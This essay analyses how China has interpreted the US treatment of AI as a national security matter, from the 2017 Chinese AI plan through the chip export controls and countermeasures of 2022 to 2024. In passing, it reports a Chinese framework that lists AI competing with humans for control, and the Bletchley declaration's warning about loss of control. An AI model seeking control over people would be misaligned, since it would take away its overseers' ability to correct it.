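# How China has read the American treatment of AI as a national security matter

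## What securitization means and who speaks for China

Since 2018, and especially since October 2022, the United States has treated advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a national security matter. Washington has restricted the sale of AI chips to China, prosecuted people for taking AI secrets there, and signed military contracts with the American companies that build the most capable AI models. Those companies have warned that Chinese rivals copy their work. Chinese officials, state media and scholars have closely followed and interpreted these developments.

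If China's leaders see an American measure as an attempt to hold their country down, they may spend more to become independent of American technology. They may at the same time become more eager to talk, since accidents with powerful AI are more dangerous when two governments distrust each other. But China might have taken the same course whatever Washington did.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

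Securitization occurs when a speaker presents an issue as a threat, usually to the nation, that is grave enough to justify exceptional measures, and an audience accepts the claim. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the idea its standard form in the 1990s.

The American chip controls of October 2022 show all four elements. Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, traces them to speeches that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave that autumn. Sullivan was the speaker, and the threat he claimed was that China would catch up in advanced computing and put it to military use. He argued that a modest American lead had once been enough, but that the United States now needed as large a lead as possible. The audience included Congress, the American companies that would lose sales, and the governments of allies such as the Netherlands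 and Japan, whose firms make chipmaking machines. The exceptional measure was a set of export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods abroad. The controls covered advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, and they led American firms to pull their staff out of Chinese chip factories. The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Triolo, a consultant and a critic of the controls, thinks that set soon became very large.

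A government can securitize a real danger or an imaginary one, so calling this securitization does not settle whether Sullivan was right about the threat.

Chinese scholars use the same theory, and some of them are careful on this point. Ding (2023), in *美国对华关系安全化评析*, a Tongji University study of how Washington securitizes its relations with China, grants that securitization can be useful, because a society has to put a new risk on the political agenda before it can govern it. Ding objects that American governments have turned an emergency procedure into a routine one. In Ding's account, politicians first tie trade or technology to national security, then look for someone to blame and settle on China. Toughness wins votes in American elections even when the policy fails, so failure leads to more toughness. If that is right, Beijing has little to gain from concessions. But Ding also attributes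 most of the perceived Chinese threat to the prejudice of American politicians, and so rejects the American claim without analysing it further.

### Threat talk and risk talk in the United States

Researchers can use texts to study how Americans securitize AI. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) collected 25 American "speech acts" from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They coded the texts with 30 labels, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each label occurred and which occurred together.

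They found two ways of talking. Threat talk involves an enemy, urgency and an extraordinary response. Risk talk concerns diffuse dangers that regulators can manage over time. Two official documents show the contrast. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report also referred to China 696 times. Scientists' statements mostly differed from both in treating humanity as the thing in danger.

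The threat talk grew out of a belief that AI will decide the balance of power between rival states, and out of defence institutions' habit of putting national security before global concerns. Risk talk came from administrative agencies that already had regulatory tools. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also considered whether the party in the White House mattered, but judged their evidence on this inconclusive.

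They expect talk of threats to push states to militarize AI, spend more on the race and take less care, and to make agreements harder to reach. At the extreme, a state might attack a rival's data centres before the rival pulled too far ahead. They cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended to Congress a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. But they also think national self-interest can sometimes help everybody. If Washington makes its AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal.

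The study's sample is small. A more serious limit is that counting words in speeches cannot show whether an audience was persuaded, and securitization succeeds only when it is. The study also leaves out the foreign audience, the people in Beijing who read the same speeches and see their country cast as the adversary.

### What Chinese readers respond to

Chinese commentary comes back to four kinds of American action.

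- Export controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. As Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) summarized it, companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences, because Washington fears diversion to China.
- Espionage cases, together with the wider charge that Chinese AI rests on theft. A House committee gave its 2026 report the title "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must", which Xiao (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, took as a sign of a hardening view in Washington.
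- Security rhetoric from AI companies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has accused several Chinese companies of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The company also experimented with identifying users in China, as Zhang (2026), in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, recounted.
- Defence ties, above all the open partnerships between leading American AI companies and the country's military and intelligence services.

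### Who speaks, and how much each voice shows

Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, outranks everyone else in China, and his words can be traced into policy. In April 2025 he chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's group of top leaders. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), CSET's English translation of the official summary, adds that these sessions take place about every six weeks and that each covers a single subject, with a lecture by an outside expert and a speech by Xi. The only earlier session on AI was in October 2018. In 2025 Xi called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that the national plan for 2026 to 2030 closely mirrors that wording.

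However, the public sees only a short text from such a session, released by Xinhua, the state news agency. The April 2025 text did not mention the United States, so specialists had to infer the motive, and those writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session reached different conclusions. Triolo took Xi's call to master high-end chips as a direct response to American policy. Helen Toner of Georgetown University thought it notable how little had changed from earlier party messages. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, thought China was doing what governments everywhere were doing. A Politburo summary is therefore good evidence of what the leadership wants done but much weaker evidence of why.

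The ministries are more direct about Washington. On 17 November 2026, the day after the new chip rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures". In a statement that day, which appeared in English in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for a return to consultation. The commerce ministry's statements deserve closer reading because it runs China's export licensing, including the controls on rare earths, and can carry out its threats. Foreign ministry spokespeople answer questions on every subject and reuse the same formulas for years. A repeated formula shows only that the position has not changed, and a shift is more likely to show in a new or missing phrase. The defence ministry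 holds monthly press conferences, where its remarks on American military AI show what the armed forces want outsiders to hear but reveal little about what the Chinese military is building.

Among the media, Xinhua carries the authorized texts and *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee. Even at this level the emphasis varies. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of party leaders that sets policy for years ahead, called for oversight of AI safety. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that an official explainer published afterward focused on jobs, privacy and international norms, while an opinion article in *People's Daily* went on to discuss the dangers of large models themselves. *Global Times*, a more combative paper from the same publishing group, has an English edition for foreigners. It is useful when it prints ministry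 statements in full, but its own commentary is often more strident than the government's. Yuyuan Tantian is the state broadcaster's social media account, started in 2019 during the trade war with the United States. One of the broadcaster's executives has likened such accounts to light cavalry in the battle for public opinion. Foreign reporters watch it for hints of official thinking, though its posts do not commit any ministry to a position.

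Scholars matter more in Chinese AI policy than an American reader might expect. They sit on government advisory bodies, and officials consult them. Chinese executives, by contrast, are less eager and less able than American executives to shape public debate, as Sheehan observes. Some scholars work at institutes close to a ministry, such as the China Institute of International Studies, which is part of the foreign ministry, and others work at universities. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held unofficial, or track-two, talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019, according to the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

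These scholars disagree in print. Cai and Wang (2025), of Fudan University, write in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* that the United States wages technological competition like a war, using strategies of attrition, denial and punishment to keep its hegemony. Lu and Cai (2025), of Tongji University, agree in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* that national security is at the centre of American AI policy, but they find considerable room for cooperation on safety, technical standards and stopping the spread of AI weapons.

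Both of those articles were written in Chinese for academic journals, but Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, often writes for foreigners. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation. It appeared in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* shortly before official talks, and the centre posted the Chinese version with a note that it was for reference only. Such an essay is evidence of what a well-connected scholar wants Americans to believe about China, though it may also be sincere. The journal articles are not necessarily franker, since their authors write under censorship and often with state research money, as Cai and Wang did.

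Company founders know best what a shortage of chips does to an AI laboratory. Xiao reports that two founders, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, have recently spoken publicly about AGI and the need for safety evaluation. But companies must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before they can legally launch it in China, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes how the party's political goals constrain firms and scientists. These pressures make a founder's admission that chips are scarce more credible than a founder's praise for national policy.

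Censorship also makes it hard to tell why a subject gets little discussion in China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that Western essays about the future of AI circulate freely there, and it finds no coherent official line on the subject. One American paper on deterrence between the two countries got less attention. Its topic is more sensitive, but it is also less interesting to readers who mainly want to know what the technology will do, and either reason could explain the difference.

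### One word for safety and security

Translation adds another difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". At the 2025 study session, Xi said that AI must be 安全、可靠、可控. CSET translated this as "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", and China Daily, a state newspaper, as "safe, reliable and controllable". DigiChina had translated the phrase as "secure, reliable, and controllable" when Chinese leaders used it in 2018.

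The Chinese wording was the same in 2018 and 2025, although the English alone could suggest that Beijing's concern had shifted from hackers and foreign suppliers to AI that goes wrong. Sheehan thinks the phrase had for years referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology. The real change in 2025 was that Xi called the risks "unprecedented" and the summary gave them a whole paragraph, where earlier summaries had given them a sentence or two.

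Context sometimes settles the meaning. The Third Plenum's clause on AI *anquan* appears in a passage on public safety, near food, medicines and biological hazards and well apart from the party's remarks on online content, so "safety" is the natural reading. Other documents use the word more broadly. An official committee's 2024 framework for AI *anquan* includes the possibility that AI might compete with humans for control. It also includes the "malicious" blocking of the AI supply chain by other states, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) reported. That makes American export controls an AI *anquan* risk too. The chatbot standards that regulators issued in 2025 begin their list of 31 risks with violations of "core socialist values". China Media Project concludes that Westerners who see China converging on their idea of AI safety should be warier. That is fair for the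 chatbot standards but less persuasive for the plenum's clause, which concerns public safety.

### The standard phrases

The most common Chinese charge against Washington is that it overstretches national security, using it as a pretext for economic restrictions. Scholars call this 泛安全化, literally "pan-securitization". Ministries prefer a verb phrase, 泛化国家安全概念 ("overstretching the concept of national security"), which the commerce ministry used in November 2026 (凤凰网, *美国限制远程获取先进半导体，商务部回应*, 2026). Ding distinguishes pan-securitization, in which one field after another becomes a security question, from "excessive securitization" (过度安全化), which is a matter of intensity. When a commercial contest turns into a contest for survival, losing becomes unbearable, and each side tries to cripple the other instead of outdoing it.

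The phrases for China's own response vary more in translation. State media's English, as in Beijing Review's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), is only one of several versions.

| Chinese phrase | Meaning | English versions |
|---|---|---|
| 泛化国家安全概念 | Overstretching national security | Global Times: "generalized the concept of national security" |
| 自立自强 | Self-reliance: mastering core technologies without depending on foreign suppliers | CSET: "being self-reliant" |
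| 新型举国体制 | New whole-national system: state-led mobilization of companies, laboratories and money toward a strategic technology | CSET: "new structure for leveraging national capabilities"; Beijing Review: "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide" |
| 自主可控 | Under China's own control, free of risky foreign dependence | CSET: "autonomously controllable"; DigiChina: "independent/indigenous and controllable" |

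The new whole-national system sounds like a war economy in some of these versions and an administrative reorganization in others. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who contributed to the DigiChina forum, describes a mixed system in which the state supplies organization and resources but accepts that the market delivers the breakthroughs.

### Hardening, room for cooperation, or both

Signs of hardening would include firmer talk of self-reliance and, more convincingly, spending, rules against American products, and retaliation. Signs of room for cooperation would include official talks, joint commitments, and working channels between the two governments. Evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Xiao's April 2026 essay argues both that American controls are speeding up China's efforts to build its own technology and that the same rivalry makes dialogue on military AI more urgent.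 Party advisers often say that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and someone who believes that can call for both faster and safer AI without seeing a contradiction.

Chinese statements need to be compared with China's actions, but neither is enough to establish what the American measures caused. China's leaders were already calling for self-reliance and treating AI as a security matter for their own reasons before October 2022. If they took a harder line after that date, they could have been reacting to Washington or continuing a policy they had already chosen.

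## Before October 2022: technological self-reliance before the AI chip controls

### The 2017 national AI plan

On 20 July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). It argued that the major developed countries were already using AI to become more competitive and protect their national security, and that China had to do the same.

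The plan called for China, by 2020, to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, China was to lead the world in some AI technologies. By 2030, it was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

The State Council had several kinds of security in mind. It wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results, and it expected AI to help keep society stable, for instance by detecting shifts in the public's mood early. It also admitted that China lacked high-end chips, core algorithms and original results in basic theory. But it still wanted China to remain open to foreigners. In the same document it endorsed open-source sharing, left companies to choose their technologies, and called for China to take part in AI research around the world.

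Officials presented all this mainly as economic policy. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, described the plan as a major step in a strategy of growth through innovation. A smaller 2016 plan, which CSET translated as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, had also promised "new momentum for economic development". The 2017 plan kept that aim but put international competition ahead of it.

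### Zeng's case that Beijing securitized AI

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng, a professor at Lancaster University in England, applied securitization theory to official Chinese discourse on AI. Zeng concluded that the central government was itself turning AI into a security matter, and thinks it did so for a domestic purpose, to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public.

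The central government had to persuade others because it could not carry out the plan alone. In a later book, Zeng describes Chinese AI policy as largely decentralized. The central government issues general instructions, and local governments work out their own strategies with companies and research institutes. Local officials who are told that AI is a matter of national security presumably infer that spending on it will please Beijing.

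Zeng thinks the message worked partly because it drew on old anxieties about technology. In the official account of Chinese history, foreign powers humiliated the country for a century after the Opium War of 1839 because it had fallen behind them. The party also worries about its own hold on power. In *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*, Zeng (2020) described AI as one of several digital tools that the party uses both to improve public services and to strengthen authoritarian rule. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a computer analysis of policy texts, supports this, as it found *anquan* (safety or security) at the centre of the Chinese texts and closely linked to social stability. The party's concern about stability did not come from American export policy and would remain if that policy became friendlier.

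Securitization also requires an audience that accepts the threat, and Zeng's case is weaker here. Zeng thinks the security language helped to convince people inside China. But Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, cites research showing that local governments put AI's economic potential ahead of the central government's worries about defence and global competition. They may simply have seen a chance to build industrial parks. Parks and subsidies are also ordinary Chinese industrial policy, not the exceptional measures that securitization theory describes.

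Even so, if Beijing was calling AI a security matter in 2017, later American measures cannot be the only reason it does so now. The plan is better evidence for this than Zeng's article, which appeared in August 2021, after Washington had acted against ZTE and Huawei. Zeng also counts great-power tension among the causes of the trend.

The United States did influence China before the controls, but largely by example. Zeng (2025) found that American success in AI had become a primary source of anxiety among Chinese strategists, who admired the American lead and wrote more about catching up than about overtaking. Because this anxiety came from American success, the United States could not have relieved it by selling China more chips.

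Zeng's book argues that China's own security talk encouraged the United States and its allies to see China as a security problem, which made investors and skilled workers more wary of Chinese AI. The 2021 article had already warned that an inward-looking techno-nationalism could seriously damage the industry Beijing was trying to build.

### ZTE and the fear of chokepoints

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies for seven years from selling to ZTE, a partly state-owned maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. ZTE had pleaded guilty to selling American technology to Iran and had then broken the terms of its plea deal, as CSIS's *ZTE, the Telecom Wars, and Cyber Spies* recounts. The company depended on American parts such as Qualcomm processors and Corning glass. ZTE said the ban threatened its survival, according to Fortune's *The U.S.-China Face-Off* (2018).

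The case showed what Washington could do to any Chinese company that relied on American chips, though it was not about AI. Xi told an audience at a technology company that the Chinese people must "cast aside the illusion and rely on ourselves", according to CSET's *Why Blacklisting Huawei Could Backfire*. *Study Times*, the newspaper of the party's school for senior officials, called the ban the biggest alarm for China's industrial and technological security since the country began to open its economy. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) quotes that article and several others that demanded an end to chokepoints, meaning technologies that a foreign government can withhold.

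Chinese analysts saw the ZTE case as part of a larger pattern. Segal's *Seizing Core Technologies* (2019) found that they viewed American limits on investment, Huawei and exports as parts of one strategy to contain China's rise in science and technology. That reading overlooks ZTE's guilt. It also fits poorly with President Trump's rescue of the company within months, after Beijing had made ZTE a condition of trade talks. But CSIS's *Beyond the Whiplash of the ZTE Deal* argued that the rescue showed American sanctions were open to bargaining. Relying on American suppliers was therefore still risky.

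Influential Chinese disagreed about what to do about their country's economic dependence on the United States. Gewirtz (2020) describes three positions. Li Qingsi of Renmin University thought the ZTE case had disillusioned those who wanted to build China's economy on American help, and called for self-reliance. Jin Canrong, at the same university, preferred to use American dependence on China as a weapon. He suggested banning rare earth exports to the United States, or restricting the American companies that earned $380 billion a year in the Chinese market. Zeng Peiyan, a former vice premier, warned that separating the two economies would be a disaster for China, the United States and the world.

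*People's Daily* also published differing views. In one article, it demanded a new wave of domestic innovation so that nobody could cut off China's chip supply. In an editorial quoted by China-US Focus, it warned that closure would "lead to a blind alley". Self-reliance in 2018 did not yet mean giving up on foreign technology.

### The 2018 Politburo session and the China Initiative

On 31 October 2018, six months after the ZTE ban, Xi led the Politburo's first study session on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University, a member of the committee advising on the 2017 plan, gave the lecture. In the official summary, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. He told officials to pay attention to China's shortcomings and make sure core AI technologies were firmly in the country's own hands.

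The summary does not name the United States, and much of it concerns industry, health care, education and public services. But the timing suggests that the leaders had American pressure in mind. Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018) note in *Weekly Report 2|4 10.27.2018-11.2.2018* that the session followed a Politburo meeting on the economy, which was under pressure from the trade dispute. On 26 October, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had told the standing committee of the national legislature in a lecture on AI that China should develop its own core AI technologies and devices, according to CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a note from an Indian research centre. China's leaders were thus calling for independence in AI four years before the chip controls, although only after they had seen from ZTE's case how damaging dependence could be.

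The day after the Politburo session, the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. Many of its cases against university scientists instead concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or posts, and several collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022, conceding that the initiative had created a perception of bias against people of Chinese descent. China's foreign ministry had attacked the programme as an abuse of national security meant to hold China back.

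The initiative made Chinese researchers in America feel less welcome, but its effect on Chinese AI policy is hard to isolate. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, lists both American scrutiny of Chinese students and scholars and the loss of advanced chips among the changes that led Beijing to stress domestic innovation. It adds that Xi also had political and ideological reasons. The big disputes over stolen AI secrets began in 2024.

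### Huawei and the listed AI companies

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American technology. An official at the Central Party School told the newspaper *Guangming Daily* that Washington's strategic aim was clearly to curb China's high-tech development. The damage was limited at first because, as Gewirtz notes, Asian chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung could keep supplying the company. In 2020 Washington extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Tan and colleagues think this was also a revelation, because it exposed how much of the world's chip production depended on American tools and designs.

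In October 2019, the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organizations to its Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek and Hikvision, citing their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. China's foreign ministry responded to the human rights charge, accusing Washington of interfering in China's internal affairs. The five companies were national champions before the listing, since the science ministry had already chosen them to build national AI platforms. But the listing exposed the AI industry to the danger that ZTE had faced.

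Two weeks after the Huawei listing, Chinese officials began to propose legal countermeasures. By the end of 2021 China had a new export control law, two sets of rules against foreign sanctions and an anti-sanctions law. Tan and colleagues point out that China had either lacked such laws or barely updated them since the 1990s, which suggests that the American measures surprised Beijing. The government also ordered public institutions to remove foreign computer equipment and software.

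### How an old slogan became urgent policy

The same study provides the best evidence that ZTE and Huawei changed Chinese policy. Tan and colleagues collected 482,220 articles from Chinese official newspapers between 2005 and 2021 with "innovation", "science and technology" or "technology" in the title, and counted terms such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance" by month. Use of these terms first rose in April 2018, the month of the ZTE ban, and spiked again after the Huawei listing. Before 2018, mainly security-focused newspapers used them, and only occasionally. Afterwards the terms spread to general and economic newspapers, while talk of international cooperation levelled off and then declined.

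Tan and colleagues explain this as a coordination problem within the government. The planning agency and the armed forces had long worried about foreign technology, while the commerce and foreign ministries valued the gains from trade. Each side could defend its view as long as nobody knew how dangerous dependence was. The ZTE case gave the leadership an example that every ministry understood.

Policy documents changed along with the newspapers. From 2018, the party leadership, the legislature and the State Council referred far more often to chokepoints and to the new whole-national system of state-led mobilization. In 2021, the legislature called for funding for self-reliance, particularly in chokepoint technologies. Xi's speech on the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 connected technology with national security only once, but in his speech on the next plan he called security "a prerequisite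 for development".

Henry Farrell, one of the study's four authors, writes in Programmable Mutter's *Why China is going it alone on technology* that the finding is "correlation, not causation" and that nobody can observe a world in which Washington left ZTE and Huawei alone. The timing still counts against explanations based on slow changes in the balance of power, because those would not produce a jump in a single month.

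The word counts may exaggerate how new the worry was. China's 2016 innovation strategy already aimed to stop core technologies from being "subject to the control of others". Gewirtz shows that Xi had promoted a broad idea of national security since 2013, and that in 2015 the government set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency in ten core technologies. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) instead explain AI policy since 2017 as moving in cycles with China's view of its own technological and economic strength. This is compatible with a large American effect, because losing chips gives a government good reason to reassess its strength.

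It seems most likely that Beijing wanted self-reliance before 2018, and that the ZTE and Huawei cases led to funding, laws and broad support among the ministries for that goal. Central control over AI was also tightening before the October 2022 chip controls. Bartley argues that American export bans led Beijing to shift more of AI development from local to central control, but two of the documents Bartley cites for closer central coordination, one on data centres and one on uses of AI, date from July 2021 and August 2022.

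## October 2022 to 2024: chip controls and the first official talks on AI safety

### What the October 2022 rules restricted

Washington had cut ZTE and Huawei off from American technology because it accused each company of particular acts. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools for every buyer in China, regardless of conduct.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, announced the rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). American companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful computing chips, computers that contained them, or goods for a supercomputer. To stop China from making such chips itself, the bureau also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping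 an advanced chip factory in China. For logic chips, which do calculations, "advanced" meant 16 or 14 nanometres or below, where smaller numbers mark newer generations. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial", while the bureau would judge those for foreign-owned factories case by case. As with Huawei in 2020, the rules covered some chips that foreign factories made with American technology.

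When the United States banned sales to ZTE in 2018, the company regained its suppliers by paying a large fine and replacing its managers. Chinese AI laboratories could not do the same after October 2022, because they had not lost access to chips through anything they had done. Earlier that year, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had tried restricting individual companies' sales of particular AI chips. In October it issued a general rule. Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) called the rule an "effective embargo".

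American officials gave two reasons for the rules. In the bureau's announcement, they cited weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal from the State Council's 2017 plan. At a public briefing on 13 October, the bureau also adopted Jake Sullivan's aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible", according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). Beijing has responded almost entirely to this second reason, which, unlike the first, would also justify objecting to better AI in Chinese hospitals.

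Even Americans disagree about which reason mattered more. Triolo cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the bureau, who holds that the controls were not meant to preserve American technological dominance. But Triolo points out that nobody in the industry considered 14 nanometres cutting-edge in 2022, since the leading factories had already reached 7 and 5. This makes the Chinese suspicion more plausible but does not prove it, because a chipmaker that masters an older generation is also learning how to make the next one.

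### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept the calculating speed of its A100 chip but cut the exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold this version in China as the A800. On 17 October 2023, the bureau dropped the exchange speed criterion, which brought the A800 under the controls. It also required licences for exports to many other countries from which chips might reach China. On 2 December 2024, it extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly, and added 140 organizations to the Entity List.

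After meeting China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok in early 2024, Sullivan said that the world should expect regular updates to the chip controls because the technology kept changing, the South China Morning Post reported in *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. That is a reasonable argument for updating the controls, but it meant that a chip a Chinese company could legally buy one year might be illegal the next. Nothing in the process let Beijing avoid new restrictions by making concessions.

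### From harm to companies to a right to develop

At first Chinese officials complained mainly about trade. The day after the announcement, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Washington was abusing export controls to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony", and predicted that the measure would "isolate and backfire" on the United States, as The Independent reported. On 10 October the commerce ministry said that the controls hurt American exporters as well as Chinese companies, according to Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US’ chip export controls* (2022). At a foreign ministry press conference on 14 October, Mao made the standard charge of "overstretching of the national security concept". The state newspaper China Daily was already presenting the controls as part of a systematic push to contain China's technological rise.

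The industry's response was milder. In a statement of 13 October, the China Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the "arbitrary" interference with trade, but it asked Washington to return to the existing forums where governments and chip companies consult each other. Its members depended on foreign equipment, and harsher language would not have helped them buy it.

Xi greatly broadened the accusation in March 2023, when he told members of China's national political advisory body that Western countries, led by the United States, were practising "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He made a similar case to President Biden that November in Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), Xi objected to export controls, investment screening and sanctions,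 and called the stifling of China's technology an attempt to "deprive the Chinese people of their right to development". He also said that China had no plan to surpass or unseat the United States, and that outside forces could not stop China's growth.

Mao had spoken of harm to companies, while Xi spoke of harm to a right of the whole Chinese people. This is close to how securitization theorists describe a threat claim, except that Beijing was making the claim about American export policy.

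Xi repeated the point by telephone on 2 April 2024. In the bilingual account posted by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office (2024), he rejected "de-risking", the Biden administration's word for reducing dependence on China, and said that American measures were creating risks. He said that if Washington was set on containing China's high-tech development, China was "not going to sit back and watch" (不会坐视不管). Earlier in the call, he had said that China would not "sit on its hands" (不会听之任之) over Taiwan. Xi still called Taiwan the first red line, but he was now threatening a response over technology in about equally strong language.

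Biden kept the chip controls while denying that their aim was to contain China. At Woodside, in the Chinese account, he said that the United States did not seek to contain China or to separate the two economies. The National Interest's *The Joe Biden-Xi Jinping Summit* quotes a similar assurance from Beijing's account of the Bali summit in November 2022, five weeks after the chip controls. On the 2024 call, Biden said that Washington would keep protecting its advanced technology "without unduly limiting trade and investment", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Phone call sees Joe Biden and Xi Jinping clash* (2024). Chinese officials published his assurances about containment themselves but judged Washington by the controls.

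Chinese scholars agreed more on the accusation than on the reasons for the controls. If Ding is right to blame American elections, the controls may have no coherent strategic purpose, and evidence that they harm American companies may do little to change them. Cai and Wang believe Washington is deliberately defending its hegemony, in which case it can be expected to drop the controls once they stop holding China back. Lu and Cai believed the United States was hostile but still favoured cooperation on AI safety.

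### The WTO complaint and the metals

On 12 December 2022, China filed a complaint about the chip controls with the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its commerce ministry accused Washington of using national security to obstruct normal trade. American officials replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. WTO rules contain an exception for essential security interests, and Washington has long held that each government decides for itself when it applies. WTO panels had rejected that argument three days earlier, in cases about American steel and aluminium tariffs. But the United States could appeal to a higher body that had no judges, because Washington had blocked their appointment. By the end of 2024, the chip case had not moved past consultations. The complaint let Beijing present itself as the defender of the trade rules but had no visible effect on the controls.

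China had more leverage in metals. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences to sell gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips and other electronics. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium. The foreign ministry said the rule was not aimed at any country, but Wei Jianguo, a former vice minister of commerce, warned it was only the start of China's countermeasures. China Briefing's *Xi-Biden Meeting* also lists it as retaliation. China announced tighter controls on graphite on 20 October 2023, three days after the first American revision of the chip controls. It banned most sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after the next one.

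China's restrictions on gallium are among the Chinese actions in these years that are easiest to connect with an American measure. Beijing had long wanted chip factories, but it had no comparable history of withholding gallium from American buyers. Triolo argues that the American controls forced Beijing to take a licensing system for critical minerals seriously, and the dates support this at least for 2023 and 2024. Jin Canrong had already proposed doing the same with rare earths after the ZTE ban.

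Chinese officials also retaliated against the American chipmaker Micron. In May 2023 China's internet regulator, citing security risks, told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying the company's memory chips. The United States had provided a model for this kind of restriction and had also justified its own on security grounds.

### Bletchley Park and Woodside

On 18 October 2023, the day after the first revision, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "unilateral bullying", according to Business Today's *China accuses US of abusing export control on semiconductors* (2023). The same day, at a summit in Beijing, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China proposed that regulators test AI systems according to their level of risk, and supported discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI. China also opposed using technological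 monopolies and coercive measures to cut countries off from AI supplies. Officials must have prepared the initiative before they saw the revised rule. China's offer to cooperate on AI risk therefore included an objection to export controls from the start, and American negotiators should have expected to hear it again the following May.

Two weeks later, China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing a declaration at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in the most advanced systems. This was the language of Western AI safety researchers, and it was much more specific than the standard Chinese formula of "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who represented China, said that all countries had an equal right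 to develop and use AI. The declaration imposed no obligations, but it put the Chinese government on record that loss of control was a real danger.

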